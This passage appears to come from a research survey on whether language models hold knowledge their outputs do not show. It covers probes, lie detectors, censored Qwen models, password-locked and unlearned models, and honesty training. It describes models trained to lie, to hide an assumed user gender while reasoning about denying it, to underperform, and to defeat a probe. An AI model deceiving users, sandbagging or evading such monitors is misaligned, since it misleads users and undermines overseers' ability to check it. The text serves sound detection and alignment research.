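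The probe also introduces new errors. The middle model got 82 of the 1,200 questions wrong, and the probe was right on 63.4% of those, or about 52. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, which is only 22 more correct answers than the model gave, so it must have got about 30 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly.

### When the ranking is upside down

Moving a cutoff can't help if the margin ranks false statements above true ones. This happened when Villuri and colleagues told models to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03. Reversing the margin's sign would have raised the AUC to 0.97, so the output contained the verdict, but the model had attached it to the wrong letters.

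In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Some rankings were below chance even though the answers weren't arbitrary letters. On newspaper articles, the post-trained Qwen3-8B generally preferred the answer "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts, with a ranking equivalent to an AUC of about 0.24. An offset common to all texts can't cause this, because it shifts every margin equally and doesn't change their order.

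Probes separated the human and AI texts well in every model, but the models probably had no latent knowledge of which texts were by an AI. A classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper articles to short chat messages, they tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. The hidden states contained information about style, and each probe learned from the labels which style meant "AI" in one collection of texts.

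Laubrock's other test is harder to dismiss in this way, since counting words is unlikely to reveal whether "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true. Probes classified such negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers. Post-training fixed this problem, but on the authorship question it made the models' rankings worse on average.

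### Predictors that don't need the model's hidden states

Most earlier studies let a model write an answer, then trained a probe to predict whether the answer was right. Villuri and colleagues did this with written conclusions and compared the probe with a classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe had an AUC of 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize as wrong from the text alone. This is less of a concern for one-word answers such as "Hartford", which have few visible features that could reveal an error.

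A probe can also succeed by using information in the question itself. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with classifiers given only the question's text, topic and expected difficulty. The hidden states improved the prediction of whether an answer would be right by at most about three percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, and by 21 to 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B on two other sets of questions. Kazei points out that Llama's developers had trained it to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, which may have strengthened the signal.

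The spread of the output probabilities is another predictor that takes little compute. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of physics questions, a classifier based on that spread had an AUC of 0.727, and a probe's AUC was 0.033 higher. With only 135 groups of questions, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.074 to 0.141, so the result doesn't establish that the probe adds anything or that the two are equal.

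Another model's hidden states can serve the same purpose. Ashuach and colleagues found that another model's states often predict a model's success about as well as its own do, except on factual questions where the two models differ. On those questions, the model's own states had an advantage of about 5% of the distance to a perfect score, or 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC. These figures imply that its own states had an AUC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 there, averaged over layers. The advantage appeared in all nine combinations of model and dataset and grew in later layers, so it is probably real, but it amounts to very little private information about whether the model will be right.

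The choice of output score also matters in multiple-choice tests. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. They concluded that models encode knowledge they fail to use. Whether finding that knowledge requires reading hidden states depends on how well the best output score would identify the correct option.

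In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found that choosing answers from a model's hidden states was much more accurate than using a simple output score. They took 50 questions with known answers and averaged the difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers, which gave them a direction. For each new question, they chose the option whose hidden state lay furthest in that direction. On a science test with Gemma-2-2B, this method got 66.5% right, while choosing the option whose text had the highest probability got 44.4%.

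That output score is a weak baseline because the probability of an answer's text also depends on its length and how common its words are. Across five models, the direction scored up to 32 points higher on factual questions and 38 to 52 points higher on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Another output score comes from listing the options with letters and comparing the letters' probabilities. A model might do much better with all the options in its prompt, which would mean that some of the apparent hidden knowledge was already in the outputs.

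### Recall and truth

Some errors are hard to detect from either the outputs or the hidden states. A model may correctly say that Barack Obama studied in Chicago but wrongly say that he was born there, because it strongly associates Obama with Chicago. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model recalls the same association in both cases, so its hidden states look alike.

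To test this, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. If that changed the output more than it did on average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. Otherwise they classed it as unassociated, as when a model picks a city for an obscure person it has no information about. For Llama-3-8B, 16% of the errors were associated.

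Probes distinguished correct answers from unassociated errors with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but from associated errors with AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. Part of this result follows from the method, which selects associated errors for their resemblance to correct answers in one respect. But the two also resembled each other in other parts of the computation.

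In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible result with a different method. They tested earlier findings about truth in hidden states on text that the models had generated themselves, and the findings only partly held up.

Llama's hidden states contained some information about associated errors that the probability of its answer lacked. On these errors, the best probe had an AUC of 0.69, while the probability of the answer had 0.49, no better than guessing. The conclusion that hidden states don't reflect truth is therefore slightly too strong. Cheang and colleagues didn't ask the model to judge its own answers, which might have revealed the same information.

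### How much of the Inside-Out result survives

Gekhman and colleagues reported in *Inside-Out* that a probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often than any of three output scores. A misplaced threshold can't explain this. Their measure, K, compares candidate answers to the same question, and adding a constant c to every score changes nothing:

S(q, a) + c > S(q, b) + c exactly when S(q, a) > S(q, b).

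On the question about the Volvo B58, P(True), the probability that the model calls an answer correct, was 0.941 for "BMW" and 0.926 for "Volvo". Both are far above 0.5, so the model is too lenient, but a stricter cutoff wouldn't fix the error. The wrong answer scored higher, so any cutoff that accepts "Volvo" also accepts "BMW". K depends only on the order of the scores, so it isn't affected by whether the model recalls anything about the question's subject, as long as that raises or lowers all the scores together.

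P(True) is also closely related to the margin that Villuri and colleagues used. Gekhman and colleagues asked the model to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, and calculated P(True) from those two letters alone. If m is the logit of A minus the logit of B, then

P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

P(True) always rises with the margin m, so ranking answers by either gives the same order. *Inside-Out* had therefore compared its probe with the same score that explained most of the gap in the logic task, and the probe still did better. By the three diagnoses, its result is a case of misalignment.

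P(True) might have performed better with a different prompt. Gekhman and colleagues used only one, which asked for a letter as the answer, and the logic experiments showed that a model can attach a verdict to the wrong letter. This can't have happened throughout, since P(True) was the best output score in every setting. But an unreliable link between verdict and letter would still make its ranking of answers less accurate. Using words instead of letters, or averaging over several prompts, would show whether the ranking suffered in this way.

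Biases that differ between candidate answers are another possible explanation, because they don't cancel out when the answers are compared. A model may be more likely to approve a famous name than an obscure one, whatever the question. The probe could learn to correct for that from its 2,000 labelled questions, while the output scores were used without any such training. A fair test would train a classifier on the same questions, using only the three output scores and simple facts about each answer, such as its length.

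An even stronger test would have the model compare answers. K is computed over pairs, so a researcher could show the model each pair and ask which answer is right, in both orders. P(True) judges one answer at a time, but showing "Volvo Buses" and "BMW" together may help the model recognize that the question concerns a bus. If these comparisons ranked the answers as well as the probe did, there would be no hidden knowledge under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, which requires an internal score to outperform every possible output score.

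Nobody has reported such a test on the questions in *Inside-Out*. The average lead of 40% comes from comparing one trained internal score with three untrained output scores, so it could shrink considerably, though a better internal method could increase it. For now, *Inside-Out* gives good evidence that these models' usual output scores miss some of what a trained reader can find, and weaker evidence that the outputs don't contain it.

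### Information that the model does not use

Finding information in the outputs shows that the model uses it at least somewhat, which a successful probe of the hidden states does not show. If valid conclusions get higher margins than foils, then whatever distinguishes them inside the model has affected the logits, even if the effect is too small to change the answer.

The arithmetic shows why. When a model has to choose between two words, its answer depends on the final hidden state h only through the margin

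m = u · h,

where u is the difference between the two words' lists of numbers. In the first section's example, u is (1, −2, 0), so the third number has no effect on m. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, and a probe can use any combination of them, including ones that have no effect on this answer. Some may matter for other outputs, and some may be by-products of earlier steps.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a small model that learned to complete sequences of brackets. After "( [", the next closing bracket must be "]", because it has to match the most recent open one. Probes could read this bracket from the hidden states, along with the number of open brackets and the distance between matching brackets. Removing the information about number and distance had almost no effect on the model's performance, but cutting the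 connection through which it looked up the most recent open bracket made it fail. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers interfered with a connection in one case and with parts of the hidden state in the others.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did a similar experiment on truth. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer deceptively. They split its hidden state into thousands of features, then listed the features that a truth probe relied on most and the features to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists.

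Removing 16 features that were on both lists flipped 13% of the answers between True and False. Removing 16 that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. It isn't surprising that the shared features had a larger effect than the probe-only ones, since they were on both lists partly because the answer was sensitive to them. The 6% result shows that the features a probe relies on can have some effect on a model's answers and still be a poor guide to what drives them.

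In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features unexpectedly changed 86 answers from True to False and only four from False to True, without making the answers more accurate. The removal had made the model less likely to answer True, whether or not the statement was true. A change in the output therefore shows that the model uses a feature, but not what it uses the feature for.

The same kind of experiment could show whether Gemma uses the information behind the probe's preference for "Volvo Buses". A researcher could remove the features that the probe relies on and see whether this changes P(True) or Gemma's answer when asked if BMW makes buses. If neither changed, but removing other features did change them, the information would be unused, like the third number in the example.

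## Experiments on models known to be withholding an answer

Most of the models in the experiments so far had no reason to withhold an answer. Other researchers study models whose training or instructions lead them to withhold what they know, and test whether a detector can detect when they do. To score a detector, the researchers need to know whether the model knew the right answer when it gave a wrong one, and they can't determine this from the wrong answers alone.

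### Why a false answer doesn't prove a lie

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes that the sky is blue. But it may have come to believe the claim, or have learned to write "green" after certain questions without any belief about the sky. A good lie detector should not flag the answer in the last two cases, but a tester who has labelled all the model's answers as lies will count this as a failure.

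A probe can also be wrongly credited with detecting lies. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the two versions' hidden states with an AUC of at least 0.9997. But the direction that separated them was almost useless on reworded questions, and fine-tuning strongly changed the hidden states whatever the training data contained. Zolfaghari does not claim that the version trained on wrong answers still knew the right ones, and if it didn't, there were no lies for the probes to detect.

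Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use animals to separate reflex from strategy. A stick insect deceives predators by its appearance rather than by anything it does. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, is harder to classify. It may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, learned habit looks more likely. Smith and colleagues recommend testing models similarly, by varying the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes as a strategy would.

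Cooney and colleagues point out that proving what a model believes is circular, because showing that it believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies that some method can detect.

Researchers have used three main kinds of proof that a model is withholding an answer: it gives the right answer under another prompt, it gave the right answer before it was trained to withhold it, or it writes the right answer in its reasoning.

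### Alice, Bob and the first testbed

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built the first testbed of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, making 96 "quirky" models. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a rule that produced plausible mistakes if it contained Bob. For sums, Bob accepts a result whose first digit is one too high, such as "34 + 21 = 65". The answer a model gives for Alice is the evidence that it has the knowledge to answer correctly for Bob.

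Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. Probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the right answer, even though the model was now giving Bob's answer. Some probes on later layers tracked Bob's answer instead.

Their hardest test used only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe closed:

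(AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor, from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, averaged 0.53. The ceiling, from a probe trained on the truth with Alice's prompts, averaged 0.87. The best probing method reached 0.79, which closes about three-quarters of the gap. It closed 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones.

It is less clear that these models were withholding anything, because several of the question sets ask "Does Bob think that…?", and a model that gives Bob's mistaken belief has answered correctly. The experiment shows only that a model can hold its own judgment in its hidden states while it outputs someone else's, as the predictor in the vault example must do when it models a viewer.

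### When the second prompt changes the belief

Later studies compared a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers under pressure. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models this way. For example, a model might state a fact when asked neutrally, then deny it when playing a company's press officer. But when GPT-5 reviewed the suspected lies with all the background information, about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the cases in which a model seemed to change its answer to please the user were probably random variation between answers.

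Smith and colleagues found a subtler problem when they told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini then called itself Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Asking it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself, in which case its false statement was sincere.

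A model that gives a false answer may also be writing fiction. The MASK benchmark defines a model's beliefs by the answers it gives without pressure. One MASK prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who could hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by describing its own ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, as if writing a short story. When Smith and colleagues told models playing such roles that they could stop, the models almost always went back to calling themselves Gemini. An author who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying, so MASK may be wrong to label such responses as lies.

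A correct answer under another prompt shows only that the model knows the fact when given that prompt. Cooney and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the model must know that its statement is false during the same conversation in which it makes the statement. Evidence from another prompt comes closest to meeting this standard when the two prompts differ as little as possible and neither gives the model a character to play.

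### Censorship in released models

All of these researchers had to induce the false answers themselves. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead studied models that developers had trained to censor political subjects before release. They mainly used Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The questions covered 12 topics: COVID, the Dalai Lama, Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward, Hong Kong, Liu Xiaobo, Taiwan, the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, Tibet, the Uyghurs, Xi Jinping and Xinjiang.

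Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 questions, selected the ones that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 for the final test. The scores therefore don't measure how often the models censor in general. For each question, they compiled a list of facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, and had another model check them. The lists contained more than 1,500 facts in total.

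The first evidence that the models knew the facts was that they sometimes stated them. Qwen3-32B usually denied that Chinese policy had harmed Uyghur culture, but occasionally described restrictions on the language and religion. Some of the facts are also hard to guess. A model might guess that people remember the Tiananmen protests with candles, but it would be unlikely to invent the Goddess of Democracy, a statue listed among the facts for the same question.

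Attempts to elicit the facts provided more evidence. The table gives the average honesty score, for which another model rated each answer's accuracy and completeness from 0 to 100.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 17.2 |
| Fine-tuning on general honesty data | 52.0 | 40.2 |
| Text completion outside the chat format | 62.9 | 34.8 |
| Example answers in the prompt | 66.1 | 25.8 |
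| Uncensored GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 94.0 |

Example answers worked best for the larger model and honesty fine-tuning for the smaller one. When Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten answers to each question, fine-tuning raised the share of facts that the smaller model mentioned from 26.5% to 73.2%. Text completion and example answers also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1's honesty score rose from 15.3 to 82.6 with text completion, and Qwen3.5-397B's rose from 27.1 to 75.6. No method eliminated false answers.

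The fine-tuning examples taught models to answer truthfully when a user asked whether their previous reply had been honest. They didn't mention the censored topics, so they couldn't have taught the models the missing facts. But honesty training may not explain the improvement, because fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also helped, as did filling the prompt with example conversations unrelated to truthfulness. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that some of the methods work by weakening the censorship. Under either explanation, the models already had the facts.

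A prompt that invites criticism of the Chinese government might also lead the model to fabricate plausible accusations. Asking about fictitious events in the same way would show how often this happens. This objection applies less to the smaller model's improvement after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning data did not invite such criticism.

### Recognising one's own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the censored models could recognise their own false replies. They showed each model its own replies, presented them as another model's, and asked whether each was accurate. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of false replies flagged and the share of truthful replies passed. Guessing gives 50% on this measure.

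| Detector | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini reads the reply | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The censored model reads it as another model's | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The censored model says whether its own reply was false | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Probe trained on unrelated facts | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Reading the text worked clearly better than the probe for the larger model and about as well for the smaller one, though the probe takes less compute. This fits the earlier finding that a model's outputs often contain most of the information that can be extracted with a probe.

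The smaller model did worse than chance at judging its own replies. It reported errors in 20.5% of its false replies and 51.6% of its truthful ones, but it flagged 95.5% of the false replies when they seemed to come from another model. Hopkins and colleagues likewise found that models judged lies better in the third person. The smaller model had the information it needed to judge the replies, but whether it used that information depended on whose reply it appeared to be judging.

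This result also makes it less likely that post-training had changed the models' beliefs. If Qwen believed the official account, it should have approved of replies that repeated it. But a model could flag such a reply because it sounds like propaganda, without knowing which of its claims are false. The smaller model also flagged 29% of truthful replies, so it wasn't only reacting to errors. Testing the models on a mix of true and false claims, all written in the same official style, would show whether they were recognizing false claims or reacting to the style.

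### Hiding an answer and having it removed

Police examiners can use the Concealed Information Test to check whether a suspect knows details of a crime without relying on a confession. The examiner presents a true detail among plausible decoys, such as the stolen necklace among other pieces of jewellery. If the suspect's body reacts more strongly to the true detail, the suspect probably recognises it.

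Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, copies this test in a method called Probe of Internal Recognition. The model receives a multiple-choice question, and the probe reads the hidden state at the last token of each option. To find out what recognition looks like, Dingeto takes questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide the answer, and averages

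x_correct − (average of x_wrong)

over them, where x is the hidden state for an option. The result is a direction. As in Armstrong and colleagues' method, the probe picks the option whose hidden state lies furthest along it.

Dingeto told eight models from five families to answer wrongly. A probe picked the right option with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where guessing would give 0.25. On questions that the models couldn't answer anyway, it scored 0.28 to 0.40, whereas a probe that relied on how correct options are worded would have done well on those too.

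Dingeto then studied models trained to withhold answers. A model counted as knowing an answer if, before that training, it had answered correctly in every rotation of the options. But training can also destroy knowledge. Developers sometimes do this on purpose, which is called unlearning, to remove information that could help someone build a weapon. A model that had unlearned an answer would also meet this test, so Dingeto checked whether a prompt or password could still bring the ability back.

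| What was done to Gemma-2-9B | Probe's accuracy on questions it had known | On questions it never knew |
|---|---|---|
| Training to answer wrongly unless a trigger is present | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Password lock, added by other researchers | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Unlearning | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Before unlearning, the probe's accuracy on the questions in the last row was 0.85. The test therefore distinguishes a model that withholds an answer from one whose hidden states no longer contain it.

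That doesn't quite show that the answer is gone, because the unlearning method in the table disturbs the hidden states for the forgotten subject, and the probe reads those same states. Dingeto acknowledges that other researchers have recovered much of the "unlearned" knowledge with light fine-tuning. The probe can't distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge the model can't retrieve, which Calderon and colleagues call an empty shelf and a lost key. The disturbance can also spread to other subjects. After unlearning that targeted only cybersecurity, the probe's accuracy on biology fell from 0.91 to 0.68.

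A model can give a low probe reading even when it is withholding an answer. After Dingeto trained one model to defeat the probe, the reading fell to the level for questions whose answers the model did not know, although the model kept its ability.

When the model isn't trained to evade the probe, the probe seems to detect something the model uses. Dingeto added the recognition direction to the hidden states of a wrong option, and Gemma chose that option 18.9% of the time. Random directions of the same size had this effect 0.5% of the time, and a direction that favoured the option's letter never did. Most answers didn't change, so recognition only partly determines them. Still, few of the truth probes in earlier experiments have passed a comparable test.

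The outputs again contained much of the same information as the probe. On the password-locked model, the probe distinguished hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.89, and a detector that used only the model's outputs reached 0.85. Combining them gave 0.93. The model assigned unusually low probabilities to its wrong answers, which revealed that it was withholding the correct ones. The probe's advantage should be larger on a model that conceals answers confidently, because its outputs would contain fewer such signs.

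### Lies that the model writes out

Cooney and colleagues looked for proof of a model's hidden belief in the reasoning it writes before its reply. They trained 13 models to keep a secret, covering every combination of seven kinds of secret and two base models except one, which didn't lie consistently. One kind of model invents citations about AI safety, another does badly on maths questions in English, and another assumes that the user is a woman. When asked about this directly, the last one writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny it, then replies that it has no information about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues discarded every conversation in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

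This is the only one of the three proofs that shows the belief in the same conversation as the lie. But the models had learned from examples that included such reasoning, so they might have reproduced it without relying on it. The method also excludes any lie that a model tells without first writing about it. Smith and colleagues expect such lies to become more likely as models get better at reasoning without writing it down.

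For comparison, Cooney and colleagues told 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors they tested tended to work better on more capable models. They then applied the detectors to the trained liars. The table gives medians, and the results for prompted lies come from the base models of the trained liars.

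| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a model that read the reasoning, reached 0.82 on the models trained to lie. Comparing this score with the others isn't fair, because the researchers had kept only lies that could be identified from that reasoning.

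The first probe's balanced accuracy is barely above chance, but its AUC of 0.75 means that it scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time. If its scores follow normal distributions, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 68%. Much of its failure therefore came from using a threshold set on other data, the same miscalibration that made Qwen3-0.6B answer YES to everything. Even 68% would be far too low to support a confident claim about what a model believes.

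Training isn't the whole reason for the drop either. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make the base models hide the user's gender, the first and third detectors still failed. These detectors seem to have trouble with this kind of lie whether it comes from a prompt or from training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its lower score on the trained version is probably due to the training.

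Hopkins and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models to detect lies. On the types of lie used in training, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on new types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75. Some of the new examples may not have been lies. In one setting, a model chooses a multiple-choice answer because a star marks it, then explains the choice without mentioning the star. If the part of the model that writes the explanation has no access to what caused the choice, the model is making up a reason rather than hiding the real one.

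### Concealment as a use of knowledge

Withholding differs from a performance error because a model that reliably misleads people has to use its knowledge to avoid the right answers. Suppose a model answers twenty questions with four options each and gets them all wrong. Guessing would produce this result only 0.3% of the time, so it is strong evidence that something in the model distinguishes the right answers.

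Many kinds of withholding don't require the model to use the fact it withholds. A model that refuses every question about Tiananmen Square only has to recognise the subject. Some password-locked models learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, which they could do without working out the right answers. The tour company's model may have memorised "Sydney" as its reply to tourists. In all these cases, evidence that the model knows the answer has to come from something other than the withholding.

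The best evidence that models use a fact they withhold comes from models that act on the fact while denying that they know it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained the first of the models that assume the user's gender. The training examples never stated the gender. Some paired questions about subjects such as health with answers that suited a woman (or, in another version, a man), and others showed the model denying any knowledge of the user's gender. The model then chose answers that suited the trained gender on new questions that did not indicate the user's gender.

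Cooney and colleagues also tested such models on requests less similar to their training. One request was to translate into French "Yesterday I went to the bakery on the corner", where the form of the verb depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. In such tests, the earlier model trained to assume the speaker was a woman assumed a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues' own models followed the trained assumption in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with the other. Gender was relevant to every test, but the response didn't always have to specify it, so even a model with a firm belief wouldn't reach 100%.

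This state is strictly a belief rather than knowledge, since the real user may be a man. Evans requires a belief to serve many distinct projects, and this state comes closer to meeting that requirement than anything in the experiments on failed recall. It affects the model's advice and its French grammar, and in the newer models it also appears in the reasoning behind the denial. It combines with other information, such as the rules of French, as Stich requires of a belief.

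Failed recall provides weaker evidence of this kind. If a model can complete a passage about the band Love and Money with the name of its bassist, but can't give the name when asked, it has probably stored the name. But the stored name may have no effect on anything while the model is failing to answer. When a model picks a wrong answer by avoiding the right one, the right answer helps determine what it says. Concealment therefore strengthens the case that a model knows the answer, provided that the false answer depends on the true one or the hidden fact guides other behaviour.

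Dingeto's steering method could test for the first kind of dependence. Suppose a researcher tells a model to answer wrongly and adds the recognition direction to one of the wrong options. If the model uses recognition to decide what to avoid, it should avoid that option and may sometimes give the true answer by mistake.

Stronger evidence of knowledge doesn't settle whether the model is lying. Smith and colleagues say that knowing any two of belief, desire and action lets us infer the third. We can usually guess what a dog wants, so we can infer what it believes from what it does. But we are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its aims. Saying that a model is deceiving someone involves a claim about its aims, unlike saying that it failed to recall a name. When the model writes *allée* instead of *allé*, this is good evidence that it takes the user to be a woman. Its denial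 is weaker evidence that it means to mislead her, because its training examples included the same denial.

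## Experiments that train models to report what they know

The models that assumed a user's gender had learned from examples to deny doing so. Developers can also train models to report what they know. Whether this works depends on why a model isn't reporting it.

A model can give an honest report only if it has a state with the relevant content, such as a record that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The part of the model that produces the answer must have access to that state, and the model must be disposed to say what the state indicates when asked.

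Among the invented models that called Sydney the capital, the one that never learned the correct answer lacks the content. The models that can't recall the answer, or lose it in a late layer, lack access to it. The tour company's model lacks only the disposition to tell tourists.

Fine-tuning can change which facts a model has stored, how well it recalls them, and its disposition to report them, but not every change makes the model more honest. Teaching a model that Canberra is the capital of Australia adds a fact, and strengthening the connection between a stored fact and the answer improves recall. Honesty training in the ordinary sense changes the disposition, so it can't make a model report a fact it doesn't have. At most, it can get the model to say "I don't know", which requires some state that tracks whether the model has the fact.

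### When labels teach agreement with the labeller

Developers usually train a disposition by rewarding answers that people judge to be right. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, analyse what such rewards can teach. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value that the model itself considers most probable. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if

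P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = z | o) for every other possible value z,

where o is what the model has observed and P is the model's own probability. If a model that reads weather reports gives sunshine a 60% chance and cloud 40%, "sunny" is its honest answer even if the day was cloudy.

A capable enough model with enough information will guess correctly, so its honest answers will also be true. This is a reason to reward true answers, but some questions are too hard for the labeller to answer. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a model learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. If the engineer labels every training example correctly, a model that reports whether the code works will give the same answers during training as one that predicts the engineer's verdict. The two will differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. The model that predicts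 the verdict is a version of the human simulator from the vault example.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the labeller makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that earns the maximum reward in all circumstances is such a simulator. They also prove that training may still produce a simulator when the labeller makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, provided that the training method does not favour some models over others that perform equally well.

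In practice, training methods tend to find simple solutions before complicated ones, and modelling an engineer's blind spots may be more complicated than checking code. The proof therefore shows that correct labels don't guarantee an honest model, but not how often they will fail to produce one. It also covers only methods that evaluate a model by its behaviour, so it might not apply to a method that inspects hidden states.

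### Telling the model how its labeller errs

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) keep the faulty feedback but describe the labeller in each training prompt. After training, they describe a better labeller in the prompt. They hope the model already has the knowledge to satisfy that labeller and will now use it.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether a user had solved a one-digit addition problem correctly. Its basic reward depended on a suggestibility score, s, which set how much the labeller rewarded agreement with the user.

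| | The user is right | The user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model says "correct" | 1 or s, whichever is larger | s |
| The model says "incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

In training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If the values were evenly spread, their average was 1, so a model without information about s would get the same average reward for approving wrong sums as for rejecting them. A model with that information would get more reward by rejecting wrong sums when s was below 1 and approving them when it was above 1.

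Harris and colleagues then tested the model with a label of 0%, which describes a labeller who isn't suggestible at all. The false-positive rate, or how often the model approved wrong sums, was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels and 47.6% for models trained with randomly shuffled labels. Accuracy rose from 51.5% without labels to 73.8% with them. The averages with labels combine nine training runs, of which six produced a model that followed the labels and three did not.

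Before any of this training, the model was only 52.6% accurate on sums that it could almost certainly do, so the labels seem to have changed what it did with its knowledge. But whenever s was below 1, the training had already rewarded the truth, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had seen. The method also requires somebody to know how the labeller errs, and in the vault example nobody could say which thefts the viewers had missed.

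A second experiment tested style more than knowledge. Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing. Another model rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop caused by training on slanted articles.

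### Using a lie detector to assign labels

Another approach improves the labels by using a probe on the model's hidden states to flag replies that look deceptive. A careful, expensive labeller checks the flagged replies, and a cheap labeller that is easy to fool handles the rest. Cundy and Gleave proposed this approach in 2025, and Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*.

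The replies answer prompts that contain sensitive information. In one, an assistant learns that an activist's personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. The activist asks how the protest plans are going, and a deceptive reply doesn't mention the leak. Because the sensitive information is always in the prompt, the training mainly affects the model's disposition to disclose it.

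Hollinsworth and colleagues simulated both labellers. A truthful reply has a score of 1, a lie that the detector misses has 2, and a lie that it flags has −1. The chance that the truthful reply wins a comparison with a lie is

e^T / (e^T + e^L),

where T and L are the two scores. A missed lie therefore wins 73% of the time and a flagged one 12%. If the detector catches 60% of lies, lies win only about 36% of all comparisons, so on average the labels favour the truth. But the lies it misses still win most of theirs, and a model can learn that difference. This is a case of the learnable mistakes in Friedl and colleagues' proof.

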